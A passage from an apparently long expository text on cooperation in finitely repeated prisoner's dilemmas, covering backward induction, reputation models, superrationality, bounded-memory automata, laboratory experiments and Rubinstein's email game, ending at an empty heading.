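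A three-round game shows how this can raise a player's expected payoff. Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann will always defect. He defects in round 1, but she cooperates. He now thinks there is a probability p that she will copy in round 3 whatever he does in round 2. Cooperating in round 2 lowers his payoff in that round by 1 and raises his expected payoff in round 3 by 3p, so it is worthwhile if p is at least 1/3. Ann had thought there was a probability q that he would respond to her cooperation by cooperating in round 2. Cooperating in round 1 lowered her payoff in that round by 1 and raised her expected payoff in round 2 by 3q, so it was worthwhile if q was at least 1/3. She defects in round 2, and both defect in round 3.

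If Bob reacts as Ann hoped, she earns −1, 3 and 0, while he earns 3, −1 and 0. Each finishes with 2, whereas constant defection would have given each of them 0. Ann acted rationally throughout, and Bob acted rationally given his beliefs, although his guess about her was wrong.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler call it the backward induction paradox when the reaction to a deviation makes the deviation worthwhile. They illustrate it with a short centipede game, in which players take turns to stop or continue. Player 1 can stop at once, which gives her 2 and player 2 nothing. If she continues, player 2 can either stop, which gives him 3 and her 1, or pass the move back to her. She then chooses between a split that gives her 4 and him 2, and one that gives her 3 and him 5. Under backward induction, she stops at once. But player 2 will pass the move back if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that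 she will choose the split that gives him 5, and she should continue if she thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that he will pass.

The paradox disappears if two different people with the same payoffs make player 1's two moves. The first person's surprising move is then no evidence about the second person, provided player 2 regards their choices as independent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players move in every round, so each can always draw conclusions from the other's earlier moves.

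The economist Philip Reny and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri connect the paradox to a problem with common knowledge. If a position can be reached only through an irrational move, players who reach it can't still know that everyone has been rational. A theory of the game has to allow for irrational moves even if nobody expects them. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, reports that such critics claim the assumptions behind backward induction are implausible or even incoherent.

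Binmore had questioned backward induction in 1987, and he later wrote that game theorists generally accepted his claim that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. In *Rationality and backward induction*, Binmore (1997) adds that what players should conclude from a deviation depends on the context, which the formal models leave out. Ann's cooperation in round 1 might be a slip, a sign that she cares about Bob's payoff, or a deliberate signal. If Bob thinks it was a slip, he should expect her to defect from then on. The other explanations could raise p above 1/3.

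The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply the backward-induction outcome, which seems to contradict Aumann's result. *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016) presents a model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions. Aumann and Stalnaker differ in how they interpret the condition "if the player were to reach this position".

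The difference shows up in a game with three moves. Ann can stop, which gives each player 2, or continue. Bob can then stop, which gives each player 1, or let Ann choose between 0 each and 3 each. By backward induction, both continue and each earns 3. But suppose everyone knows that Ann will stop at once, and Bob would take her continuing as a sign that she makes mistakes and will pick 0 at the end. Bob's best plan is then to stop if he gets a turn, so Ann is right to stop at once.

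On Stalnaker's reading, both players are rational at every position, because Bob may change his mind about Ann if she surprises him. On Aumann's reading, Bob's plan is irrational because it is not the best response to Ann's actual strategy, which he knows is to choose 3 at the end if she gets there. In this game, doubt about Ann's rationality lowers each player's payoff by 1, so allowing such doubts does not always favor the outcome that is better for both.

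### Aumann's reply

Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge of rationality at the start of play. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) restates the objection that the argument for Ann stopping at once depends on what would happen if she continued, but if she continued, the common knowledge of rationality on which the argument rests would no longer hold. He considers this objection unsound. He also shows that the objection does not arise in the centipede game if the players commonly know at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the positions play actually reaches, with no assumption about the other positions.

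His proof starts from the last position that play can reach under this common knowledge. If it is not the first position, the other player moved just before it and chose to continue. That player knew that play would end at the next position, and he would have earned more by stopping. Continuing was therefore irrational, so the last position play can reach must be the first one.

A similar proof works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the last round in which either player could cooperate under this common knowledge, a player who cooperates knows that nobody will cooperate afterwards. She would save 1 by defecting from that round on, and could lose nothing later, whatever the other player did in response. Both players therefore defect in every round. The proof does not depend on how either player would interpret an unexpected move, but it assumes that the other player's move in the current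 round does not depend on hers.

In the three-round example, Ann could rationally cooperate because Bob mistakenly gave probability 1 to her defecting. Aumann points out that his result requires knowledge, which cannot be mistaken in his model, and that belief with probability 1 is not enough. Ann's plan would still make sense even if each player were certain at the start that the other was rational, that the other was certain of this, and so on. The theorem therefore stands, but it does not cover players whose beliefs about each other could be wrong, however confident they are.

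Others have defended backward induction with weaker assumptions about the players. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, prove that players need to know only that everyone will be rational at later decisions, not that everyone was rational at earlier ones. Their result treats each decision as if a separate agent made it. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, define a kind of rationality whose meaning changes each time the players learn something, so a player can count as rational again after the players have learned that she was not.

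*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* assumes even less. Players need not believe that they will be rational later, as long as they do not believe that they will be irrational. The conclusion is also weaker, namely only that two initially rational players would decide at the start to defect in every round.

These defenses show that Bob can consistently treat Ann's cooperation as a lapse and expect her to defect from then on, but not that he has to. If he has good reason to think that she returns favors, ignoring that reason would be a mistake.

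### The last round between similar players

Superrational players do not defect in the last round, so backward induction gives them no reason to defect in earlier rounds. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* defines similarity for a single game, and the extension to ten rounds below is a new derivation from that definition.

Suppose the players choose afresh in each round, and each expects the other to follow a change of move with probability s, whatever has happened so far. In round 10, the last round, only the current payoffs matter, so they cooperate if s is above the single-round threshold of 1/3 and defect if it is below. In round 9 they know what they will do in round 10 and can't change it, so only the current payoffs matter again and the threshold is the same. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player therefore earns 20 in total if s is above 1/3 and 0 if it is below.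 Making the game longer doesn't change the threshold.

The same argument applies to partial cooperation. Players with Hofstadter's payoffs and s = 1/2 cooperate with probability 2/3 in a single-round game, so they do the same in each of the ten rounds.

If similarity differs from round to round, defection in the last round doesn't have to spread to earlier ones. Suppose s is 0.2 in round 10 and 0.5 in the other rounds. The players defect in round 10, so neither can reward or punish the other's choice in round 9. But they still cooperate in round 9, because each expects the other to match her in that round. Defection spreads only to rounds in which similarity is also below 1/3.

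### When the other player has defected

The similarity between players probably depends on what has happened in earlier rounds. If one player cooperated and the other defected, they made different choices in the same situation. Like Bob when Ann cooperated, a superrational player who sees this has seen a move that her theory had ruled out. She has to decide whether it was a slip or a sign that the other player reasons differently.

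Suppose she thinks he is either an exact counterpart, who always makes the same decision as she does, or an unrelated player, who cooperates at random half the time. Counterparts carry out 1% of their decisions wrongly. Her similarity to him is the probability that he is a counterpart. Now suppose she cooperates in round 9 and he defects. A counterpart would do this with probability 0.01 and an unrelated player with probability 0.5, so the odds that he is a counterpart fall by a factor of 50. If she was 90% sure before round 9 that he was a counterpart, the odds drop from 9 to 0.18, a probability of about 15%, and she defects in round 10. She cooperates in round 10 only if she was at least 96% sure before round 9.

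A history of cooperation can give her that much confidence. Each time he cooperates after she has decided to cooperate, the odds that he is a counterpart nearly double, because a counterpart does so with probability 0.99 and an unrelated player with probability 0.5. If she starts out 40% confident, six such rounds bring the odds to about 40 to 1, enough to withstand one defection. The evidence is weaker if an unrelated player might cooperate early to pass for a counterpart.

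To judge whether her opponent is a counterpart, a player should compare his move with her decision, which may differ from the move she made. If both decide to defect, they have again decided alike, so she has no reason to think him less similar. Two trigger players would never cooperate again after such a round, but two superrational players could resume cooperating at once.

If she defects by mistake and he cooperates, his move is evidence to her that he is a counterpart. But he sees only that she defected, and unless he was already very sure that she was a counterpart, he will conclude that she is unrelated and stop cooperating. She can foresee this, so their situations are no longer symmetric, even though the payoffs in the remaining rounds still are.

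A superrational player who stops cooperating for this reason behaves much like a trigger player, but she stops because she no longer expects the other player to match her, not to punish him. She would start again if she had new evidence that he would match her. Her reaction still deters defection in the early rounds, because a defector loses her cooperation for as long as she doubts him, but it does not deter defection in round 10.

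### One policy or ten decisions

A player can also choose a policy for all ten rounds at the start, and expect the other to choose the same policy with probability s. The threshold for full cooperation is still 1/3. If both plan to cooperate until the other defects, one player may consider changing her plan so that she defects in round 10 regardless. She gains 1 if the other keeps the original plan and loses 2 if he makes the same change, so she gains on average from the change if s is below 1/3.

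Constant defection is much less stable. If both players plan to defect throughout, one may consider cooperating in round 1 and continuing only while the other does too. She gains 20 if he also cooperates and loses 1 if he doesn't. Her expected gain is 20s − (1 − s), which is positive when s exceeds 1/21, or about 5%.

Between 1/21 and 1/3, no policy is stable. Players who both defect throughout would switch to the cooperative plan, then start defecting in round 10, then in round 9, and so on until they are defecting throughout again. If they instead choose afresh in each round with a fixed s, they always defect in this range. The results differ because similarity between policies is a lasting trait, and a player can find out whether the other has it by cooperating for one round, which lowers the player's payoff by 1.

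When exact counterparts move in turn, it still matters whether they choose a policy in advance or decide afresh at each move. Suppose they play a single round, a coin toss decides who moves first, and the second player sees the first player's move. If they choose a policy before the toss, the best one for both to follow is to cooperate when moving first and copy the other player when moving second, which earns each of them 2.

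If the players decide afresh after the toss, a second mover who has seen the other player cooperate already knows his move, so her decision is no longer evidence about it. Defecting earns her 3 instead of 2. The first mover, who reasons the same way, foresees this and defects. In the sequential game that Aumann's theorem covers, superrational players therefore cooperate only if they keep to a policy chosen in advance.

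### Counterfactual belief and perfect prediction

Fourny relates superrationality to common counterfactual belief of rationality, Halpern and Pass's name for the beliefs they require of translucent players. Fourny also connects this assumption with substantive rationality in the dispute over backward induction. Both assumptions extend rationality to situations that will not occur. But when a player considers a different strategy, Aumann's model keeps the other player's strategy fixed, while Halpern and Pass allow it to change.

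Fourny proves that in symmetric games the superrational outcome always passes two tests that Halpern and Pass set. A strategy passes one of these tests if its best possible payoff is at least as high as the worst possible payoff of each alternative. The superrational strategy passes because its best payoff is at least what it earns when everyone uses it. That is at least what any alternative earns when everyone uses the alternative, which is at least the alternative's worst payoff.

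The other test requires an outcome to give each player at least as much as she could guarantee herself, which here is 0. Mutual cooperation passes because it gives each player 2. But mutual defection also passes both tests, and the outcomes in which one player exploits the other fail only this one. Fourny concludes that common counterfactual belief of rationality "subsumes" superrationality in the sense that it allows superrational outcomes, but it does not imply that the players will reach them.

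Fourny's theory of perfect prediction is more demanding because it assumes that players would predict each other correctly whatever they chose. He therefore gives up what some authors call free choice, the principle that players decide independently of one another. He keeps a weaker form of freedom, in which a player could have acted differently, but the others would then have predicted that different action.

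This approach gives the second mover in the sequential game a reason to cooperate. Fourny draws on the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who holds that one should never act in a way that would have been impossible if others had anticipated it. If the first mover had anticipated that the second would defect, he would have defected too, and she could not have exploited his cooperation. So she breaks Dupuy's rule if she defects after he cooperates. A causal reasoner would object that he has already cooperated and cannot take it back.

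Fourny's theory for simultaneous moves covers games played only once. He adds that players do not have to predict each other correctly, as long as they believe they do, since they act on their beliefs. A player who holds this belief wrongly in a single-round game finds out only after she has cooperated and lost 1. In a ten-round game, she finds out after round 1 and can act on it in the remaining nine.

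## How small doubts and limited memory sustain cooperation in finite games

Backward induction can fail if one player has a small doubt about whether the other is an ordinary payoff maximizer. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved this for games whose length both players know, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their main model, Bob believes there is a small probability p that Ann can play only tit for tat. Otherwise she wants the highest total payoff, as he does. The number of rounds in which anyone defects then has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. With the running payoffs and p = 1%, at most about 1,500 rounds of a million-round game can contain a defection.

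The result holds in every sequential equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, at every point of the game, each player's plan for the rest of the game is the best one given her beliefs, and players update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

### From two rounds to ten

In a two-round game, Bob and an ordinary Ann both defect in round 2. The ordinary Ann therefore gains nothing from a good reputation and defects in round 1 too. A tit-for-tat Ann cooperates in round 1 and copies Bob's first move in round 2. If Bob cooperates in round 1, he gives up 1 for certain and gains 3 in round 2 with probability p, the probability that Ann plays tit-for-tat. Cooperating is worthwhile if p is at least 1/3.

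A third round leaves this threshold unchanged, but a fourth lowers it to 1/9. Suppose p is below 1/3 in a four-round game. An ordinary Ann can gain by posing as a tit-for-tat player in round 1, because Bob may then cooperate for longer. But if she always posed, Bob's confidence would stay at p after he saw her cooperate, and he would defect before she had made up the payoff she lost by posing.

In equilibrium she poses as a tit-for-tat player just often enough that Bob, after seeing her cooperate, gives probability 1/3 to her being one. Counting both types, Ann then cooperates in round 1 with probability 3p. If both players cooperate in round 1, both types of Ann cooperate again in round 2, and the rest of the game is worth 3 to Bob, since he could get 3 by defecting in round 2. If he defects in round 1, both types defect in round 2, and the rest of the game is worth 0 to him. Cooperating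 in round 1 therefore lowers his payoff in that round by 1 and gives him 3 later with probability 3p, so it is worthwhile if p is at least 1/9.

Every two further rounds divide the threshold by three again, to 1/27 for six rounds and 1/243 for ten. A doubt of less than half a percent is therefore enough for Bob to open a ten-round game by cooperating. Bob needs less doubt in longer games because an ordinary Ann gains more by posing as a tit-for-tat player, so he can count on her to cooperate early even though she is probably not one.

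### The general bound

Kreps and colleagues call play near the end of the game very complex and do not solve for it, but they show that the complications cannot spread far from the end. Their argument goes as follows for the running payoffs with n rounds left.

1. If it becomes common knowledge that Ann is ordinary, both players defect from then on and earn 0. Any departure from tit for tat would reveal this about her.
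2. Bob can cooperate until Ann defects and then defect for good. This earns him 2 per round against a tit-for-tat player and costs him at most 1 against an ordinary one, so he can expect more than 2pn − 1. If he has just defected, he must first win her back, and he can still expect at least 2p(n − 1) − 2.
3. An ordinary Ann can play tit for tat herself. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 4 behind her opponent, the gap that one unanswered defection opens. So she can expect at least 2p(n − 1) − 6.
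4. If Ann defects after Bob has cooperated, she earns at most 3 and then nothing. If she cooperates, she loses at most 1 now and can expect at least 2p(n − 2) − 6 later. Cooperating is better if n is greater than 2 + 5/p.

So both types of Ann play tit for tat until the last 2 + 5/p rounds, and Bob learns nothing about her before then. Each time he defects in this early phase, he gains 1 at once and loses 3 in the next round, a net loss of 2. He would accept these losses only for what he can earn in the final phase, which is at most 2 per round plus 1 overall. He therefore defects at most 2 + 5/p times in the early phase, and each time affects two rounds, his own and the one in which Ann retaliates. Adding the final phase gives at most 6 + 15/p rounds with a defection. The original count is slightly looser, at 6 + 16/p with these payoffs.

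For every equilibrium with early defections of this kind, there is another without them that is better for both players. So in the best equilibria, cooperation continues without a break until about 5/p rounds remain.

Kreps and colleagues point out that their bounds are not tight. If Bob is certain that Ann plays tit for tat, he should defect only in the last round, but with the running payoffs the bound allows defection in the last eight. The gap is much wider for small doubts. At p = 1%, the bound puts the start of the final phase about 500 rounds before the end, but extending the four-round solution shows that both players cooperate with certainty until the last ten rounds.

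Cooperation can survive even if Bob has no doubts about Ann. Suppose Ann is ordinary and Bob knows it, but she is not sure that he knows. She plays tit for tat until near the end, hoping to deceive him, and he acts as if deceived because he gains from it too. Cooperation also survives if Ann knows that Bob knows but Bob is unsure whether she does, and so on through any number of layers. Only common knowledge that Ann is not a tit-for-tat player restores constant defection. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds can also sustain cooperation.

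### Why tit for tat?

The theorem covers the case where Bob suspects that Ann might be a tit-for-tat player, but it gives no reason for him to suspect this rather than something else. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show how much the outcome depends on what the players suspect. They let each player be "crazy" with a small probability. In the prisoner's dilemma, for any feasible pair of average payoffs above 0, some kind of craziness can support that pair if the game is long enough.

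For example, suppose the crazy types follow a lopsided arrangement in which Bob always cooperates and Ann defects in every fourth round, and they defect for good if anyone departs from it. Under this arrangement, Ann earns 2.25 per round on average and Bob only 1.25. Suppose also that each player thinks there is a 1% chance that the other is crazy in this way. If an ordinary Bob departs from the arrangement, he earns at most 3 and then nothing. If he goes along, he earns 1.25 per round with probability 1% and otherwise loses at most 1 in total. He does better to go along until about 320 rounds remain, so in a game of many thousands of rounds he lets Ann exploit him nearly to the end.

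The 1982 result therefore does not show that small doubts generally favor full cooperation. Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible the irrationality behind it is. Tit for tat is somewhat plausible by this test because it is a simple rule and won Axelrod's tournament. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman derives the doubt from an evolutionary model in which rational players and tit-for-tat types coexist.

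### If the unusual player is superrational

The 1982 argument doesn't carry over directly to a superrational Ann. A tit-for-tat player's moves don't depend on what she believes about her opponent, but a superrational player cooperates only if she thinks her opponent is likely enough to reason as she does. If it is common knowledge that Bob is ordinary, Ann has no reason to expect him to match her choice, so she defects in the last round as an ordinary player would, and backward induction leads to defection throughout.

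Kreps and colleagues also found that if each player suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, constant defection is the only equilibrium. It remains an equilibrium when the doubt is mutual, since even two players with this preference cooperate only if each expects the other to. Superrational players have an advantage here, because each expects her counterparts to change their choices along with hers.

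Suppose each player in a two-round game is superrational with probability p and ordinary otherwise. An ordinary player who cooperates in round 1 gives up 1, but gains 3 in round 2 if the other player is superrational. Ordinary players therefore cooperate in round 1 only if p is at least 1/3. The threshold is the same if tit-for-tat players replace the superrational ones.

If p is below 1/3, ordinary players defect at once, so cooperation in round 1 identifies a superrational player. Two superrational players who cooperate in both rounds earn 4 each, while one who meets an ordinary player loses 1. Superrational players therefore earn 4p − (1 − p) on average, which is positive if p is above 1/5. When p is between 1/5 and 1/3, they cooperate with each other, including in the last round, while ordinary players never cooperate.

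In longer games, ordinary players have more reason to pose as superrational, which makes cooperation weaker evidence that a player is superrational. A superrational player cooperates in the last round only if she is by then at least 1/3 confident that the other player is superrational too. If every ordinary player posed until the last round, her confidence would stay at its initial value p, and she would defect if p were below 1/3. In that case, cooperation can last to the end only if enough ordinary players reveal themselves by defecting earlier. Tit-for-tat players do not have this problem, because their moves do not depend on what type of player they think they face.

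### Settling for almost the best

In 1986, the economist Roy Radner proposed another explanation for cooperation in finite games, one that does not rely on doubt about the other player. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) summarize it in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, writing that players are content to come close to the highest payoff they could get. In the resulting epsilon-equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing her strategy.

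Suppose two trigger players know they will play N rounds. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 1/N per round. Full cooperation is therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever ε is at least 1/N. In a hundred-round game, each player gives up 0.01 per round by not defecting, compared with an average payoff of 2.

The sacrifice looks small because it is spread over the whole game. A player who reconsiders in the last round would earn 3 instead of 2 by defecting. If players judge each deviation by its gain per remaining round, two players with ε = 0.05 can still cooperate until 19 rounds are left and then defect. Defecting one round sooner would gain a player 1 over the remaining 20 rounds, exactly 0.05 per round. As in the 1982 result, the number of final rounds without cooperation does not depend on the length of the game.

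The weakness of this account is that players knowingly pass up a gain. Radner's condition fits someone who finds the best strategy too much trouble to work out, but it takes very little effort to see the gain from defecting in the last round.

### Machines that cannot count

Limited memory can prevent a player from defecting at the right moment, even if she is trying to maximize her score. The mathematician Abraham Neyman proved this in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) for players who must use finite automata to carry out their strategies. A finite automaton is a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, which is called its size. Its current state determines its move, and its next state depends on its current state and the other player's move. An unconditional cooperator needs one state, while tit for tat and the trigger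 strategy need two each.

Defecting for the first time in round N, the last round, takes far more states, at least N. Against a steady cooperator, a machine receives the same input every round, so it can count rounds only by entering a new state each time. A machine with fewer than N states returns to an earlier state by round N and repeats its moves from there, so if it defects at all, it first does so before the last round.

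This is enough for a simple equilibrium in which both players are limited to fewer than N states and both choose the trigger strategy. A machine that defects before the last round gains 1 and loses at least 2 afterward, so neither player can do better. Both earn 2 in every round, including the last.

Neyman's theorem also covers machines with many more states than the game has rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 3, if a million rounds is long enough, each machine could have anywhere from 100 to 10^18 states.

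The larger machines could easily count to T, so the equilibrium has to fill their memory. Roughly, the players begin with a randomly chosen exchange and must later follow a pattern that depends on it. Remembering the pattern uses the states a machine would need for counting.

Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives a wider condition, which limits only the smaller machine's size. That size must grow without bound as the number of rounds, T, increases, but more slowly than any exponential function of T. If both players' machines are exponentially large in T, with a large enough constant in the exponent, the ordinary equilibria return and both players always defect. Even the subexponential limit allows very capable players, because the number of possible strategies is so large. Writing out the number of pure strategies a player has in a hundred-round game would take more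 digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

Cooperation in almost all rounds can also be an equilibrium when the two players use different kinds of machine, provided the machines' complexity meets a condition. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a device that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold.

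Neyman's players have limited memory but no reason to use less than the limit. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), the economist Ariel Rubinstein gives players such a reason in an infinitely repeated game. His players want the highest average payoff and, among machines that earn the same, prefer the one with the fewest states. This undermines the trigger strategy. Two trigger machines cooperate forever and never enter the state in which they punish, so each player can drop that state and earn just as much with a smaller machine. But the smaller machine cooperates unconditionally, so the other player can exploit it.

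Rubinstein also lets players reconsider their machines at every stage, and proves that steady cooperation cannot then be the outcome. Players can keep a threat only if they keep using the machine states that carry it out, so they have to interrupt their cooperation repeatedly. Limited memory therefore harms cooperation when it gives a player a reason to forget how to punish, even though it helps when it prevents her from counting rounds.

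### What people do

Several of these theories predict the usual experimental pattern of cooperation early in a finite game and defection near the end. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore tested the reputation theory more directly. They varied whether subjects could build a reputation and manipulated their beliefs about whether the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The subjects responded much as the theory predicts. They also began to defect later in each game as the experiment went on, whereas they would have defected earlier if they were learning backward induction.

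Other researchers had found that subjects defected earlier as they gained experience. To resolve the conflict, Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed data on 340 subjects from five earlier experiments and ran a new one at New York University. In the new experiment, subjects played 20 or 30 games, each with a randomly chosen partner. The games lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult.

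For each version, Embrey and colleagues calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to her partner using the trigger strategy for that strategy to do as well as always defecting. This probability falls as the game gets longer, because cooperation can gain her more while a trigger player can still be exploited only once. With the running payoffs, it is 1/(2(N − 1)) for a game of N rounds, or about 6% for ten rounds.

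| Payoffs | Rounds | Required belief | Cooperation in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 85% | falls to about 20% |
| Difficult | 8 | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 4 | about 40% | mostly 40–60% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | rises to nearly 90% |

In the two middle rows, which are the most informative, subjects cooperated about equally often in round 1 of the four-round game and the eight-round game. If people cooperated because they could not reason backward through many rounds, as Nash suspected, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. A longer game seems to help mainly by making cooperation more valuable.

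Embrey and colleagues also explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Inexperienced subjects often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most settle on a threshold strategy, in which they cooperate until a chosen round as long as the other player does, and defect from then on. This reduces early defections, so the average first defection comes later. But pairs who cooperate at the start begin to defect earlier with experience. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for a first defection after round 1 became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

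At that pace, a laboratory session ends long before cooperation would disappear. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated a thousand games. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still above 80%, though slowly declining. In the other versions, it soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations sped up the decline only a little. Giving the subjects from the easy version the difficult payoffs brought cooperation below 10% in fewer than 50 games. In these simulations, the payoffs mattered more than a few unusually cooperative players.

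Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, had found a similarly slow decline in simulated populations, where partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before cooperation died out.

A longer experiment with people suggests that committed cooperators play a larger role. In August 2015, researchers had the same online participants play twenty ten-round games a day on twenty consecutive weekdays, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1 for T, R, P and S. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished. During the first week, participants defected earlier and earlier, as backward induction would suggest. After about the seventh day, the round of first defection stabilized. Overall cooperation stayed above 84%.

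The decline stopped around when most players were first defecting in one of the last three rounds. But from day 7 on, 36 of the 94 players (nearly 40%) cooperated for as long as their partners did in at least 80% of their games. They earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a simulated population without such players, cooperation unraveled all the way to round 1. When they made up 40% of the population, cooperation stabilized, and the critical share was about 10%.

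A short calculation gives the same figure. Suppose everyone except the committed cooperators defects from round 1, and one of these defectors considers cooperating until the last round. Against a committed cooperator, she would earn 52 instead of 34, a gain of 18. Against another defector, she would lose 2 in the first round. Switching is worthwhile if committed cooperators make up more than 10% of the population. With the running payoffs, the required share would be 1/19, or about 5%.

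These committed cooperators play the same role as the tit-for-tat type in the 1982 model, except that they are common and real. Their persistence may be partly due to the design, because players could guess that they would meet the same people again over the month, though they never knew when. In an exit survey, some of the cooperators mentioned the other player's welfare, others fairness or guilt, and others their own long-run interest, while some gave no reason beyond the rule itself. None of these is clearly the superrational argument, and the self-interested players who cooperated alongside them did not need to know their motives. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko still consider it unclear what exactly determines cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments.

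## When the players' mutual knowledge is only approximate

In the 1982 reputation model, a small doubt about the other player keeps cooperation going through most of a long game. Doubt can also stop cooperation between players who both want it. Conditional cooperators cooperate when they have sufficient grounds to expect cooperation in return. Two such players may each know that the other is a conditional cooperator and still not cooperate, because each suspects that the other does not know this about her. Hofstadter's argument and Aumann's theorem assume common knowledge, which rules out such suspicions. If players have only some levels of mutual knowledge, or strong confidence instead of knowledge, the outcome depends on how one player's remaining doubts relate to the other's.

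### The email game

Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes two players, here called Ann and Bob, who can each play safe or take a risk. In the more likely of two situations, both do best by playing safe. In the other, both gain if they take the risk together, but a player who takes it alone loses more than each would have gained. Only Ann learns which situation they are in. If it is the second, their computers automatically exchange messages: hers notifies Bob's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. The players then choose, each knowing only how many messages his or her own computer has sent.

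If ε is 1%, the computers send a hundred messages on average, and each message that arrives adds a level of knowledge. After the first, Bob knows that taking the risk could be worthwhile. After the second, Ann knows that Bob knows, and after the third, Bob knows that she knows. With common knowledge, taking the risk together would be an equilibrium. But in the email game, if Ann plays safe in the first situation, both players play safe after any number of messages.

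1. In the first situation, Ann's computer sends nothing and she plays safe.
2. If Bob receives nothing, the first situation is much more likely than a lost message, so he plays safe too.
3. Suppose Ann's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message went astray, which has probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply went astray, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. A lost message is slightly more likely than a lost reply, so Ann thinks it more likely than not that Bob received nothing and will play safe. Taking the risk alone would lose her more than taking it together would gain, so she plays safe.
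4. If Bob's computer has sent one reply and heard nothing more, he reasons in the same way about Ann's position in step 3. The argument then repeats for every number of messages.

*Faulty Communication* shows that this failure persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

### Two conditional cooperators

Suppose two conditional cooperators each earn 2 if both cooperate, −1 for cooperating alone and 0 for declining. These payoffs leave out the 3 a player would earn by exploiting a cooperator, because a conditional cooperator who expects cooperation cooperates. A player who counted that payoff would defect whatever she believed. If a conditional cooperator believes the other will cooperate with probability q, she expects 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from cooperating, so q must be at least 1/3 for her to cooperate.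 More generally, if cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b, the threshold is c/b.

Now suppose each player is a conditional cooperator with probability 90% and a defector otherwise. Ann's computer sends the first message only if she is a conditional cooperator, and Bob's computer replies only if he is one. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. If Bob receives nothing, he thinks there is only an 8% chance that Ann is a conditional cooperator, so he declines. If Ann receives no reply to her first message, she thinks there is only about an 8% chance that Bob is a conditional cooperator who received it, so she declines too.

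Defection can stop there. Suppose Bob has received Ann's first message and replied, but has heard nothing since. There is a 1/(2 − ε), or 50.25%, probability that his reply was lost, in which case Ann declines. There is a 49.75% probability that she received it and her next message was lost. If she cooperates in that second case, Bob expects 3 × 0.4975 − 1, or about 0.49, from cooperating, so he cooperates. Ann does cooperate then, because she knows from his reply that her first message reached him. The same holds after any larger number of messages. Two conditional cooperators therefore both cooperate whenever the first two messages arrive, which happens 98% of the time. Both declining at every point is also an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to decline should decline too.

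If cooperating costs 1.6 instead of 1, the threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53%. Bob's 49.75% is then too low for him to cooperate, even if Ann would cooperate on receiving his reply. Ann defects at the next step for the same reason, and the argument repeats, so both players defect however many messages arrive. This happens whenever c/b is above (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is just under 1/2. Rubinstein's game meets this condition because a player who acts alone loses more than she would gain if both acted. Here the loss is c and the gain is b − c, so the loss is larger when c is more than half of b.

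The calculation assumes that the computers reply automatically, that defectors cannot send a false message, and that both players know the error rate. It also assumes that messages get lost independently and equally often in both directions. Suppose instead that 5% of Bob's messages get lost but only 1% of Ann's. If Bob's last message goes unanswered, there is only a 16% chance that Ann received it, so he declines to cooperate if he has sent just one reply. But if Ann's last message goes unanswered, there is an 83% chance that Bob received it. She can therefore cooperate once she has received his first reply, and he can cooperate once he has sent his second. When errors are rare, these two probabilities add up to almost 1, so they cannot both be below 1/3.

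The same chain can also spread cooperation. Suppose both players know that Bob is a conditional cooperator, while Ann is one with probability 90% and otherwise cooperates unconditionally. If Bob receives no message, he is about 92% sure that Ann is an unconditional cooperator, so he cooperates. If Ann sends a message and gets no reply, she thinks it more likely than not that Bob received nothing. She needs a probability of only 1/3 to cooperate, so she does too, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. With a threshold below 1/2, mutual cooperation is now the only equilibrium.

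### Common p-belief

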